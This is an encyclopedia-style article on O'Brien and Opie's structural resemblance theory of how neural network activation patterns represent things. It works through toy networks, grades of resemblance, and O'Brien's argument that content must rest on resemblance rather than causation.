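# O'Brien and Opie's structural resemblance theory of representation in neural networks

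## Neural networks and the question of what their states represent

The structural resemblance theory of representation is a philosophical account of how the internal states of a neural network, biological or artificial, come to stand for things outside it. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, philosophers at the University of Adelaide, developed the theory in papers published from the late 1990s onward. It belongs to the philosophy of cognitive science, and more narrowly to connectionism, a movement that explains perception and thought by the activity of networks of simple, neuron-like units. Many connectionists offer this approach as an alternative to the classical view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, much as in a digital computer.

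Classical theorists can start from the written word as a familiar model of mental representation, but connectionists have to start from a collection of units, each active to some degree. It is far from obvious why such a collection should represent anything.

### How a small network works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry divides units into input units, which receive a signal from outside, output units, which carry the result, and hidden units, which lie in between. In a three-layer feedforward network, activity travels only from the input layer through the hidden layer to the output layer. Each unit has a numerical activation level that can vary continuously. Each connection has a numerical weight that determines how strongly the sending unit affects the receiving one. A positive weight raises the receiving unit's activation, and a negative weight lowers it.

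A hidden unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function, which typically squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, the activation of hidden unit $j$ is

$$h_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of input unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, and $f$ is the activation function.

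Suppose a network has three input units, which register how much long-, middle- and short-wavelength light a surface reflects, and two hidden units. The weights into the first hidden unit are 2, −1 and 0, and the weights into the second are −1, 2 and 1. The function $f$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, a common choice. A reddish surface produces the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The first hidden unit's sum is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, and the second's is −0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.4. Applying $f$ to these sums gives activations of 0.83 and 0.40.

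That pair of numbers describes an activation pattern, which is the activity levels of all the units in a layer at one moment. Every pattern the hidden layer can produce is a point in a square, with the first hidden unit's activation along the bottom edge and the second's up the side. This square is the layer's activation space. The reddish surface is at (0.83, 0.40). A slightly more orange one, with inputs 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, is at (0.79, 0.48), about 0.09 away. A blue one, with inputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, is at (0.48, 0.80), more than 0.5 away from the first. With three hidden units the space is a cube, and with a thousand it can't be drawn, but distances work the same way.

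O'Brien and Opie's *How do connectionist networks compute?* (2005) emphasizes that activation space is a mathematical description of physical patterns. In a brain, an activation pattern is a pattern of neural firing, and the distance between two points in the space corresponds to a physical difference between two such patterns. Their theory is about these physical differences, and the square is only a convenient way to chart them.

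The weights in the example are made up. In a working network they come from training, most often by a method of error correction called backpropagation. The weights start at random values. The experimenter has a training set of many inputs, each with the output that the network ought to give. For each input, the procedure compares the network's actual output with the desired one and then nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the gap. If $E$ measures the total error, each weight changes by the rule

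$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The name comes from the order of the calculation, which works backwards from the output layer to find each earlier weight's share in the error. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and if it goes well the network also gives the right output for inputs that were not in the training set.

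O'Brien and Opie use the term "task domain" for the things a trained network deals with and the relations among them. For a colour-sorting network, the task domain is a range of surfaces, or of the light they reflect, along with their similarities and differences.

The training set contains desired values for the output units but not for the hidden units. The network's builder decides that the first input unit will register long-wavelength light and that a certain output unit will stand for the answer "red", but nobody decides what the hidden-layer pattern (0.83, 0.40) will stand for. Training produces the hidden layer's patterns because the weights that generate them lead to few errors at the output. If those patterns represent anything, something other than the builder's decision must make it so, which is why the philosophical discussion centres on the hidden layer.

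A trained network holds information in its activation patterns, which change with the input, and in its weights, which persist and serve as its long-term memory. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, describe this memory as superpositional, meaning that every weight contributes to every pattern the network can produce, so no item of knowledge has its own weight. They count information as explicit only when a stable activation pattern carries it. Such a pattern is a distinct physical object with a single meaning, and its effects elsewhere in the system depend on its exact profile. Patterns that are still changing rapidly, before the network settles, do not count.

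Connectionists disagree about how far any of this describes a brain. O'Brien and Opie take the framework to be an idealised account of real neural tissue, in which activation levels correspond to neurons' firing rates and weights to the effects of synapses. They do not claim this for particular small models, which they call toys, or for backpropagation, which they expect to prove biologically unrealistic. They value the toys for showing, in a rudimentary way, a style of computation that brains might use.

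### Vehicles, contents and the naturalism constraint

Philosophers distinguish a representing vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical item that does the representing, such as ink on a map, a spoken word, or a pattern of activity. The content is what the vehicle represents and how it represents that thing as being. For example, a blue line on a map is a vehicle, and its content is that a river runs north of the town. The content can be wrong, because the line still represents the river as running there even if the river has moved or the mapmaker made a mistake.

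In the encyclopedia survey *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) lists the possibility of such error among the conditions that a theory of representation has to meet. Representation must also run one way, as it does from a map to the land it represents. It must also be possible to represent a distant cause and not just the nearest one, so that activity in a visual area of the brain can represent the yellow of a taxi rather than only the activity of the visual area before it.

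Martínez also distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. The status question is what makes some states of a system representations when others, such as the colour of a neuron, are not. The content question is why a representation represents one thing rather than another. For the small network above, the status question is whether the pattern at (0.83, 0.40) represents anything, and the content question is why it would represent reddish surfaces rather than ripe tomatoes or a certain state of the input layer.

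A map gets its content partly from people who look at it and think about the land. Thoughts cannot get their content this way, because the explanation would rest on further thoughts, whose content would also need explaining. Philosophers therefore require that an explanation of mental representation not appeal to anything that already represents, such as a reader's understanding. O'Brien calls this the naturalism constraint in *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015). The explanation may appeal to causes, physical structure, evolutionary history or behaviour.

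A theory of content has to explain what a state represents for the system that has it. This constraint matters for neural networks because experimenters can easily interpret a network's states themselves without noticing that they are doing so. An experimenter might record the hidden layer, find that red things produce activity in one region of activation space, and label that region "red". The label tells the experimenter something about the network. A forester can likewise learn a felled tree's age from its rings, although, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads them.

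### What might fix content

Naturalistic philosophers have mostly looked in four places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* entry describes the first three at length.

Causal or informational theorists, such as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, hold that a state gets its content from the information it carries about what causes it or would cause it. On this view, the pattern at (0.83, 0.40) represents reddish surfaces because reddish surfaces cause it.

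Functional-role theorists such as Ned Block and Gilbert Harman look at a state's causal, computational or inferential connections to the system's other representations. On their approach, the pattern's content depends at least in part on which states lead to it and which states it leads to.

A third group appeals to biological function. Ruth Millikan first set out this approach, known as teleosemantics, in full in 1984. On this view, a state represents what it, or the mechanism that produces or uses it, has the function of dealing with. That function comes from a history of selection by evolution or learning. In the example, the pattern represents reddish surfaces because training favoured weights that produce it in response to them.

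The oldest idea is that a vehicle represents a thing because it resembles that thing, either in its own properties or in its relations to other vehicles. If the resemblance is relational, the pattern would represent reddish surfaces because its place among the other patterns matches the place of reddish surfaces among surfaces in general.

Causal and teleosemantic theories overlap. Philosophers widely agree that causal links are too common to be enough for representation, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Many causal theorists therefore add a requirement of biological function, which is why Dretske appears under both headings. The overlap also explains why descriptions of the field can seem to conflict. Martínez calls teleosemantics by far the most popular programme, while O'Brien says causal theories have dominated for nearly half a century.

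O'Brien admits that most philosophers think the resemblance theory of representation is fatally flawed, but he defends it, partly because he thinks a causal link to the world does not explain how an inner state guides behaviour. The approach has since become more common. Neuroscientists routinely describe structures such as the brain's maps of its surroundings as mirroring what they represent, and Martínez reports that these "structural representations" are now an important topic of discussion.

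### The order of O'Brien and Opie's work

The first statement of the idea is O'Brien's alone. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, took up a book by Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who had argued that cognition does not follow exceptionless rules and is instead the product of the brain's non-linear dynamics. O'Brien's point was about the vehicles. If Horgan and Tienson are right, then processing and vehicles are so closely bound up with each other in a neural network that connectionists have no choice but to adopt a resemblance theory of content. (Later papers by O'Brien and Opie date this one to 1999.)

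O'Brien and Opie first drew wide attention with a theory of consciousness. In a 1999 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, published with replies from other researchers, they identified conscious experience with the brain's explicit representation of information, in the form of stable activation patterns in its neural networks. They called this a vehicle theory because it explains consciousness by the nature of the representational vehicles, which are these patterns, whereas most rival theories explain it by what the brain does with its representations.

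Identifying experience with representation raises the question of what makes an activation pattern represent anything. The 1999 article addresses this briefly, mentioning "some kind of systematic mapping" between locations in activation space and the things represented. Commentators raised worries about representation, among other things, and O'Brien and Opie answered them in *Putting content into a vehicle theory of consciousness* (1999). O'Brien later counted this reply among the published defences of a resemblance theory.

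*Connectionist vehicles, structural resemblance, and the phenomenal mind* (O'Brien and Opie 2001) combined the resemblance account of content with the account of consciousness. O'Brien and Opie (2004) then stated the theory in general terms in a book chapter, *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*. The chapter distinguished the varieties of resemblance and gave the theory the form that their later papers cite.

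O'Brien and Opie then turned to computation. Their paper on how connectionist networks compute, published online in 2005 and in print in 2006, responded to the objection that networks merely associate inputs with outputs and do not really compute. They extended the resemblance account from activation patterns to connection weights, with small trained networks as evidence. In *The role of representation in computation*, O'Brien and Opie (2009) took on critics who wanted cognitive science to drop the notion of representation altogether. They compared how digital and analog methods model the same system, and argued that cognitive science cannot explain natural intelligence without representation. O'Brien and Opie (2011) continued their work on analog computation in a further chapter, *Representation in Analog Computation*.

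In a 2015 paper, O'Brien returned to content through the old puzzle of how what a thought is about can affect behaviour if the brain moves the body by its internal physical properties alone. O'Brien argued that resemblance offers the only promising solution, and gave more weight than before to a vehicle's effect on the system that uses it. The argument does not rely on the theory of consciousness, and a reader can accept either theory and reject the other.

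O'Brien and Opie hold that a trained network's activation patterns represent its task domain because the physical relations among the patterns mirror relations among the things in that domain. A pattern represents a particular thing because it has the same place among the patterns as that thing has in the domain.

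## First-order, second-order and structural resemblance

O'Brien and Opie call the sharing of properties first-order resemblance. A bus and a tomato resemble each other in this way if both are red. In second-order resemblance, the relations within one thing match the relations within another. A musical scale and a staircase both go up in steps, for example, though notes aren't higher than one another in the same sense as stairs are. O'Brien and Opie base their theory on structural resemblance, which is a variety of second-order resemblance.

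### Shared properties

Two things resemble each other at first order when they share one or more physical properties, such as colour, mass, density or electric charge. This kind of resemblance can hold between a single vehicle and a single object. The paint in a portrait can be the same colour as the sitter's coat, and a model ship can have the same shape as the ship it represents. O'Brien thinks many public representations get their content this way, including paintings, sculptures and scale models.

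Brains can't, in general, represent things by sharing their properties. A person can think about a red ball without any part of their brain turning red or round. The philosopher Robert Cummins made this objection in 1989, in a passage that O'Brien quotes. People who believed in a non-physical mind could suppose that it somehow took on redness and roundness, but this is much less plausible for nerve tissue. People can also think about a hundred-tonne whale or the surface of the sun, and no brain tissue could be that heavy or that hot.

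O'Brien and Opie conclude only that first-order resemblance is unsuitable as a *general* basis for neural representation. The qualification is sensible, because neural activity sometimes shares a property with its cause. For instance, fibres in the auditory nerve fire in step with the vibrations of a low-pitched sound, so the firing and the sound have the same frequency. But a theory limited to such cases would leave out colour, weight and nearly everything else that people perceive and think about.

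### Matching relations

The terms "first-order" and "second-order" come from psychology. To study how people imagine shapes, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman (1970), in *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations*, asked people to judge how similar various American states are in outline, both with the outlines in view and from the states' names alone. The two sets of judgements largely agreed. Shepard and Chipman held that when someone imagines a square, psychologists should expect the internal state to be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for something quite unlike a square, but should not expect to find anything square in the person's head.

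O'Brien and Opie adapted these terms but dropped the word "isomorphism", which in mathematics means a perfect match of structure. They also credit the philosopher Mario Bunge, who in 1969 drew a similar distinction between substantial and formal analogy.

O'Brien and Opie give their exact definition in their 2004 chapter. O'Brien gives it again in 2015, and Townsend sets it out in *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis that O'Brien and Opie supervised. A system consists of a set of objects and a set of relations among them. The objects can be concrete or conceptual, and the relations can be spatial, causal, inferential or of some other kind. Let $S_V = (V, R_V)$ be the system of vehicles and $S_O = (O, R_O)$ the system of things they might represent.

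The two systems resemble each other at second order if the following holds for at least some of the objects in $V$ and at least some of the relations in $R_V$. A one-to-one mapping $f$ pairs these vehicles with objects in $O$, so that no two vehicles have the same partner. Another one-to-one mapping $g$ pairs the relations with relations in $R_O$. Whenever one of the relations holds among the vehicles, its partner holds among the corresponding objects:

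$$r(v_1,\dots,v_n)\;\Rightarrow\; g(r)\big(f(v_1),\dots,f(v_n)\big)$$

Townsend illustrates this with a map of three cities, A, B and C. The mapping $f$ pairs each dot with a city, and $g$ pairs distance on the paper with distance on the ground. If dot A is nearer to dot B than to dot C, then city A is nearer to city B than to city C. Likewise, if dot B lies between the other two dots, then city B lies between the other two cities.

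A single dot does not resemble a city in this way. Alone on a blank sheet, it could represent Paris or Adelaide equally well, because it has no relations to other dots that could match the relations between cities. The same is true of a single activation pattern. If content is based on second-order resemblance, what a vehicle represents depends on the other vehicles in its system.

Second-order resemblance is also very abstract. Pins, lights or musical notes could have the same pattern of relations as the dots, so knowing only that a system matches the three cities at second order doesn't tell us what its vehicles are made of. O'Brien uses this point to answer Cummins's objection. A brain doesn't need to be red or round to have states whose relations match those among red and round things.

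### How strict the match has to be

The definition is weak because it covers only some objects and some relations. O'Brien describes two stronger grades of match. In a homomorphism, the mapping covers every member of $V$ and preserves every relation in $R_V$, but two vehicles may share an object and some objects may have no vehicle. In an isomorphism, each vehicle has its own object, each object has its own vehicle, and the two systems have identical relational organisation. This requires that a relation hold among the objects if and only if its partner holds among the vehicles.

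| Grade of match | Vehicles covered | Relations preserved | Must every object have a vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order resemblance | At least some | At least some | No |
| Homomorphism | All | All relations among the vehicles | No |
| Isomorphism | All, each with its own object | All, in both directions | Yes |

Isomorphism is too strict a requirement, because an ordinary road map fails to meet it and is still perfectly good for driving. Most farmhouses in the region have no mark on the map, so some objects lack a vehicle. If $V$ includes everything on the paper, the map is not even a homomorphism. The name of a bay may be printed well out to sea, and the distance on the paper between the name and the nearest port matches no distance on the ground. A road drawn one millimetre wide at a scale of 1:250,000 would be 250 metres across if its width were accurate.

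According to Townsend, the 2004 chapter calls isomorphism too restrictive for this purpose. O'Brien likewise expects the match relevant to representation to usually be weaker than isomorphism. The point applies to networks as well as maps. If a little noise in the input makes the same surface produce two slightly different hidden-layer patterns, patterns and surfaces no longer match one-to-one, even if the network sorts the surface correctly both times.

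The difference between the grades depends partly on what a theorist includes in each system. If the theorist leaves the farmhouses out of $O$, and the place names and road widths out of $V$ and $R_V$, the rest of the map may well be isomorphic to the rest of the land. A claim that two systems are isomorphic therefore means little unless it specifies the objects and relations. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* gives a related warning against carrying a feature of the mathematics into the philosophical claim about representation unless that feature has a role to play there.

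Much of the philosophical literature has nevertheless concentrated on isomorphism. O'Brien cites Cummins's 1996 book, *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, as an example. Cummins had argued against resemblance based on shared properties seven years earlier, but by 1996 he had become a leading defender of relational resemblance. *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms 2004) describes him as holding that a representation's form determines its content, regardless of how the rest of the system uses it.

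Simms wrote this thesis under O'Brien and Opie but disagreed with them about resemblance. Simms argued that brains probably need some representations that do not resemble their objects, for jobs such as capturing abstract properties, combining with other representations and tracking change. This is an objection to the claim that all mental representation works by resemblance, though some of it may.

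### Physical relations among the vehicles

Second-order resemblance allows relations of any kind among the vehicles. O'Brien's example is a set of logical formulas, where one of the relations is consistency. The inconsistency of "p" and "not p" depends on the rules of logic, not on the size, shape or position of the ink.

Structural resemblance excludes such cases. O'Brien and Opie define one system as structurally resembling another when the *physical* relations among the objects in the first preserve some of the relational organisation of the objects in the second. Being longer, being brighter and lying between two other things are physical relations.

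Two kinds of thermometer illustrate the difference. On a digital display, the order of the numerals 19, 20 and 21 matches the order of three temperatures, so there is a second-order resemblance. But the numerals have that order only by the conventions of decimal notation, since the numeral 21 is not longer, darker or higher up than the numeral 19. In a mercury thermometer, the column is longer at 21 degrees than at 19, so the resemblance is structural.

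Only the relations among the vehicles have to be physical. A bar chart can structurally resemble a company's profits over ten years because the heights of the bars are physical, even though profit has no height.

O'Brien and Opie use the word "physical" in two ways within a few lines, which can be confusing. In first-order resemblance, it applies to properties that the vehicle and its object share, such as colour. In structural resemblance, it applies to relations among the vehicles, such as one bar's being taller than another, which the objects need not share. O'Brien and Opie call second-order resemblance "a formal relationship, not a substantial or physical one", and then define structural resemblance, which is a variety of it, by physical relations. These statements are compatible because the two systems share only a form, and physical relations among the vehicles give their system that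 form.

A second-order resemblance can also depend on what the vehicles cause. O'Brien and Opie call this functional resemblance, and O'Brien attributes the distinction to the 2004 chapter. For example, twelve identical lamps scattered around a room could be wired so that each lamp switches on the next after a delay, and the order in which they light up matches the order of the months. An electrician could make the March lamp come on after the June lamp by changing only the wiring. Changing which of two mercury columns is longer, however, requires changing at least one of the columns.

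Functional resemblance is close to what functional-role theorists have in mind, since they explain a state's content by its connections with other states. The distinction matters to O'Brien and Opie because a network has both kinds of relation. The distance between two hidden-layer patterns depends only on the patterns themselves. The patterns' effects also depend on the weights leading out of the hidden layer, which an experimenter can change without changing the patterns.

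Causal relations are physical too, so the word "physical" alone does not distinguish structural from functional resemblance. O'Brien makes the idea more precise with psychologist Stephen Palmer's 1978 notion of natural isomorphism, in which constraints inherent in the vehicles sustain the resemblance, so nobody has to impose it from outside.

Suppose someone records the heights of three children by cutting three sticks. If Ann's stick is longer than Ben's, and Ben's is longer than Cal's, then Ann's must be longer than Cal's, just as Ann must be taller than Cal. Someone else writes down the names and draws an arrow from each taller child to each shorter one. This person could draw arrows from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cal, then mistakenly draw one from Cal to Ann. Nothing about arrows prevents such a circle, although no three children could have heights that fit it. The person drawing arrows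 therefore has to take care to observe a constraint that is built into the sticks.

### Maps, isobars and thermometers

The road map is an example of structural resemblance, because distance on paper is a physical relation. The example is slightly misleading, though, because the relations are spatial in both the map and the terrain. The outline of a lake on the map also has roughly the same shape as the lake, which is a first-order resemblance. A reader who thinks only of maps might conclude that structural resemblance always involves a shared property.

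Isobars, an example Townsend takes from O'Brien and Opie's 2004 chapter, show that this impression is wrong. An isobar is a line on a weather map that joins places with equal air pressure. The spacing of the lines corresponds to the pressure gradient, the rate at which pressure changes from place to place. If neighbouring isobars stand for pressures 4 hectopascals apart and are 100 kilometres apart at the map's scale, the pressure changes by 0.04 hectopascals per kilometre. Where they are 400 kilometres apart, it changes by only 0.01.

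On the weather map, the resemblance pairs "closer together", a relation among lines of ink, with "steeper", a relation among pressure gradients, though the ink has no pressure gradient. Smaller gaps correspond to larger gradients, which the definition permits because any relation in $R_V$ can be paired with any relation in $R_O$. The map is also partly conventional. Without the numbers printed beside the lines, a reader could see where the pressure changes fastest but not always which side has the higher pressure.

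O'Brien and Opie illustrate second-order resemblance with the mercury thermometer, in which the length of the column varies linearly with the temperature. If the column grows by 2 millimetres for each degree, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees adds 20 millimetres, and so does a rise from 20 to 30. Equal differences in temperature therefore correspond to equal differences in length, which is a closer match than if the lengths only preserved the order of the temperatures.

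The mercury also resembles the air at first order, because after a few minutes the two have the same temperature. This shared property is important to how the thermometer works, but people read the thermometer by the length of the column.

All the dots on a map exist together, and a reader can measure the distances between them. A thermometer has only one vehicle at a time, because its column can't be 40 and 60 millimetres long at once. Its system of vehicles therefore consists of all the lengths that the column can take at different times. A hidden layer is like the thermometer in this respect, since it can produce only one activation pattern at a time.

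Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. Nicholas Shea, drawing on a notion of Peter Godfrey-Smith's, calls a set of representations an "organized family" when similar vehicles have similar contents. For example, the firing rate of a group of neurons might represent the number of items in view, with similar rates representing similar numbers. Shea distinguishes this kind of organisation from structural representation and holds that many cases of it fall short of the latter. Corey Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, starts from a more map-like case in the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring areas of the visual field. But the longer paper *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* treats structural representation as the same as analog representation, of which thermometers are a standard example.

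The disagreement is partly about words. Artiga (2026) argues that philosophers understand structural representation in several different ways, and doubts that any of these versions can serve the purposes they have in mind. The thermometer clearly has structural resemblance as O'Brien and Opie define it, because the relations among its lengths are physical and match relations among temperatures. It may or may not also count as a structural representation in someone else's sense.

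A resemblance of this kind is useful because a person or device can work with the vehicles in place of the things they represent. A driver, for example, can measure a map instead of the road. The philosopher Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning in a 1991 article, *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*. O'Brien applies the idea to a thermostat that contains a strip of two bonded metals. The strip bends by different amounts at different temperatures, so its curvature can stand in for the room's temperature. The manufacturer arranges the parts so that the strip completes a circuit and starts the furnace when it reaches a certain curvature.

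### Three colours and two hidden units

The definitions are easier to check with actual numbers. Suppose that a hidden layer with two units responds to red light of 650 nanometres with the pattern (0.9, 0.1), to orange light of 600 nanometres with (0.7, 0.3), and to blue light of 470 nanometres with (0.1, 0.9). The distance between the red and orange patterns is

$$\sqrt{(0.9-0.7)^2+(0.1-0.3)^2}=\sqrt{0.08}\approx 0.28$$

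The same calculation gives the other two distances.

| Pair of lights | Difference in wavelength | Distance between patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 50 nm | 0.28 |
| Orange and blue | 130 nm | 0.85 |
| Red and blue | 180 nm | 1.13 |

The distances rank in the same order in both columns. Red and orange are the closest together in both pattern and wavelength, and red and blue are the furthest apart. The three patterns also lie on a straight line with orange between red and blue, as it is in wavelength.

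The distances between activation patterns are not proportional to the differences in wavelength. The wavelength difference between orange and blue is 2.6 times that between red and orange, but the orange and blue patterns are 3 times as far apart as the red and orange patterns. If the distances were proportional, the orange and blue patterns would be about 0.74 apart instead of 0.85.

The strength of this match depends on which relations $R_V$ contains. If the only relation is "this pair is closer together than that pair", the three patterns and the three lights are isomorphic, because every pattern and every light has a partner and the relation holds among the patterns exactly when it holds among the lights. If $R_V$ also contains "this pair is three times as far apart as that pair", and its partner is the same ratio between wavelength differences, the match preserves only some of the relations,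 so it is neither an isomorphism nor a homomorphism. It is still a second-order resemblance. It is also a structural resemblance if the distances describe real physical differences between patterns of activity, as O'Brien and Opie say they do in a brain.

Green light of 520 nanometres is much closer to red in wavelength than violet light of about 410 nanometres is, but to most people violet looks closer to red. A network whose patterns matched the way colours look would place red nearer to violet than to green, and so would not match the order of the wavelengths. An experimenter who reports that a layer resembles "colour" therefore has to specify which relations among colours it preserves.

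The example also shows that the weak definition is easy to satisfy. If we consider only the red and blue patterns, and only the relation "the first unit is more active in this pattern than in that one", then a system needs just two objects with some relation between them to resemble the patterns at second order. Two suitcases would qualify if one were heavier than the other. The lights would qualify even if the red pattern were paired with blue light and the blue pattern with red light, because "has a shorter wavelength" can then correspond to "has a more active first unit".

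A match that covers more objects is harder to get by accident. There are six ways to pair the three patterns with the three lights, and only the original pairing keeps all three distances in the right order. Ten patterns have 45 distances between them, and a random pairing would almost certainly put some of those distances in the wrong order.

Adding objects narrows down which pattern goes with which light, but it doesn't establish that the patterns are about light. The patterns resemble three suitcases weighing 28, 23 and 10 kilograms just as well as they resemble the lights, because the suitcases' weights differ by 5, 13 and 18 kilograms, which are the wavelength differences divided by ten.

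## The argument that content must rest on resemblance

A resemblance that holds for suitcases as well as lights seems a poor basis for content, and O'Brien thinks this objection, perhaps more than any other, has made resemblance theories unpopular. O'Brien still defends them, on the grounds that what a mental state represents must help to explain what a creature does, and that rival theories supposedly cannot meet this requirement.

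### The content causation problem

Someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, and would have left it at home if they had believed that the sun was out. What the belief represents seems to make a difference to what the person does. O'Brien's 2015 paper starts from a puzzle about how it could, which O'Brien calls the content causation problem. It consists of three claims:

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content.
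2. The intrinsic properties of the brain do not fix the content of mental states.
3. The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. A coin's weight is intrinsic, but its origin in the national mint is not. A vending machine that checks only weight and size will accept a perfect forgery, because a coin's origin has no effect on the machine. If content is also not intrinsic, and the brain, like the machine, responds only to intrinsic properties, then content makes no difference to behaviour.

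Common sense and the computational theory of mind both support the claim that content causes behaviour. The claim that intrinsic properties don't fix content rests partly on thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, in which two people are alike inside but think about different things because their surroundings differ. It also follows from causal theories of content, since a link to a cause outside the head is not an intrinsic property of the brain. The claim about how the brain causes behaviour comes from neuroscience. Light and sound affect the brain, but what the muscles then do depends on the brain's state.

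O'Brien holds that the three claims can't all be true. Dennett, on one reading, gives up the idea that content causes behaviour. Burge and Robert Wilson argue that relations to the surroundings help cause behaviour if we describe the behaviour broadly enough, for example as drinking water rather than merely lifting a glass. Fodor and many others think this conflicts badly with the way neuroscience classifies behaviour.

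The most popular response is to look for "narrow content", which is content, or at least the part of it that affects behaviour, that the brain's intrinsic properties do fix. Fodor suggested that narrow content is a rule that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives the conditions under which the thought is true. Ned Block and Brian Loar suggested that it is a mental state's role inside the head. The usual objection, which O'Brien quotes from Uriah Kriegel, is that a person thinking of an apple is thinking about a fruit, not a rule or a role.

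A solution must therefore connect the thought with the apple while appealing only to what is inside the brain. O'Brien suspects this looks impossible because philosophers have said so little about what the connection is, beyond calling it "aboutness".

### Vehicle, object and interpretation

Most philosophers treat representation as a relation between two things, a vehicle and the object it represents. In the late nineteenth century, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce developed a theory of signs that added a third, the vehicle's effect on its user. Barbara von Eckardt applied this three-place analysis to cognitive science in 1993. O'Brien takes the analysis from her and calls the effect on the user the interpretation.

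When a walker sees a blue line on a map, the interpretation is a thought about a river. But if the vehicle is a mental state, appealing to a further thought to interpret it would break the naturalism constraint. O'Brien avoids this by appealing to dispositions. The thought about the river changes what the walker is disposed to do, such as heading for the bridge instead of cutting across the fields. O'Brien proposes that a mental vehicle changes such dispositions without any further thought. This avoids a regress as long as we can describe the dispositions without mentioning representation.

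On this analysis, a map that nobody uses does not represent anything, although it has the capacity to. O'Brien accepts that this departs from ordinary speech. He uses the analysis to answer two old objections by Nelson Goodman. The first is that everything resembles itself, but a painting of the Duke of Wellington does not represent itself. The second is that resemblance runs in both directions, but the Duke does not represent the painting. O'Brien replies that the painting makes people think about the Duke, while the Duke does not make people think about the painting.

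The analysis also gives a fairly plain meaning to the mind's contact with the world. For O'Brien, it is the capacity to respond selectively to particular things. This makes the job of a theory of content harder, because it must now explain how a relation between vehicle and object gives a system that capacity. The rest of the argument depends on this requirement:

1. A mental vehicle represents an object only if it disposes the system to respond selectively to that object.
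2. A theory of content must therefore base content on a relation between vehicle and object that explains this disposition.
3. The only candidates are causal relations and resemblance.
4. Causal relations do not explain the disposition.
5. Resemblance can explain it.
6. So content must rest on resemblance.

The conclusion is that resemblance is necessary for content, not that it is sufficient. O'Brien holds that the dispositions also narrow down the domain that a set of vehicles is about.

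### The thermostat and the case against causal theories

O'Brien tests causal theories by examining Dretske's version, because Dretske accepted something very like this requirement. According to Dretske, an inner state indicates a condition when the state reliably varies with the condition. If evolution, learning or a designer then recruits the state to control behaviour because of what it indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating that condition, and so represents it. In Dretske's example of a thermostat, the manufacturer connects a metal strip to the furnace because the strip's bending indicates the temperature of the room.

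O'Brien replies that the temperature causes changes in the strip, and that the strip's curvature also corresponds to the temperature in an orderly way. To find out which of these relations explains the thermostat's control of the furnace, O'Brien imagines having one without the other. If the curvature happened to match the temperature without being caused by it, the furnace would still come on at the right times. But if the strip warmed up with the room and kept its shape, the furnace would not respond. O'Brien concludes that the correspondence explains the thermostat's control of the furnace.

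Dretske's own example of magnetic bacteria gives this some support. These bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which in the northern hemisphere steer them towards magnetic north and so down into deep water, where there is little oxygen to harm them. As Millikan noted, the direction of the magnets is only correlated with the lack of oxygen, not caused by it, and that correlation was enough for natural selection to favour the magnets.

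This is a general problem for causal theories, because an object can cause changes in an inner state without giving the system any way to use them. Whether the system can respond to the object depends on the state's properties and on how the rest of the system is built. The air will affect any thermometer-like part in some way, but O'Brien points out that the hard part of designing a thermostat is finding one whose changes can operate a switch.

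Resemblance is supposed to fill this gap because a vehicle that resembles its object reproduces something about it. Once the thermostat contains a vehicle that resembles the temperature, the manufacturer only has to connect the furnace to that vehicle.

O'Brien's example of the strip that keeps its shape is weaker than it appears, however, because it does not separate causation from correspondence. The room's temperature no longer changes the strip's curvature, so the curvature has lost both its causal link to the temperature and its correspondence with it. The strip's own temperature has kept both, since the room still heats and cools the strip, and the two temperatures still correspond degree for degree. The furnace fails to respond because the switch is sensitive to the strip's shape and not to its heat. Neither a causal link nor a resemblance guarantees that the rest of a system will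 be sensitive to the right property.

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, add that O'Brien is unfair to Dretske, who usually defined indication by probability. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if and only if

$$\Pr(C \mid R) = 1$$

Dretske's definition of indication does not mention causes. A strip whose curvature reliably correlated with the temperature would still indicate it, even if the temperature did not cause the curvature, so Dretske can agree that the thermostat would still work. O'Brien anticipates this reply and answers that such a broad notion of indication makes Dretske close to a resemblance theorist. If so, the argument defeats only theories on which the causal link itself fixes content, and Dretske's is not clearly one of them.

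The claim that there are only two candidate relations is also open to question. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) lists causal-informational and historical relations as the two that philosophers widely consider central. O'Brien counts "historically caused by its object" as a causal relation, but a history of selection also includes the effects for which evolution or learning kept a state. O'Brien has to show that adding such a history doesn't help. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives an argument of this kind, which it credits to Mark Bickhard. Past generations of frogs may have had neurons that fired when flies were near, but those events lie outside the frog now snapping at a fly, so they cannot play a causal role within it.

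### The earlier argument from circularity

In their 2004 chapter, O'Brien and Opie had already argued for resemblance by eliminating its rivals, but on different grounds. Following von Eckardt, they divided a theory of mental representation into two parts, one that explains how vehicles get their content and one that explains how the system interprets them. According to Nirshberg and Shapiro, O'Brien and Opie's doubts about rival theories in that chapter concerned circularity, not the causal weakness of a relation between vehicle and object.

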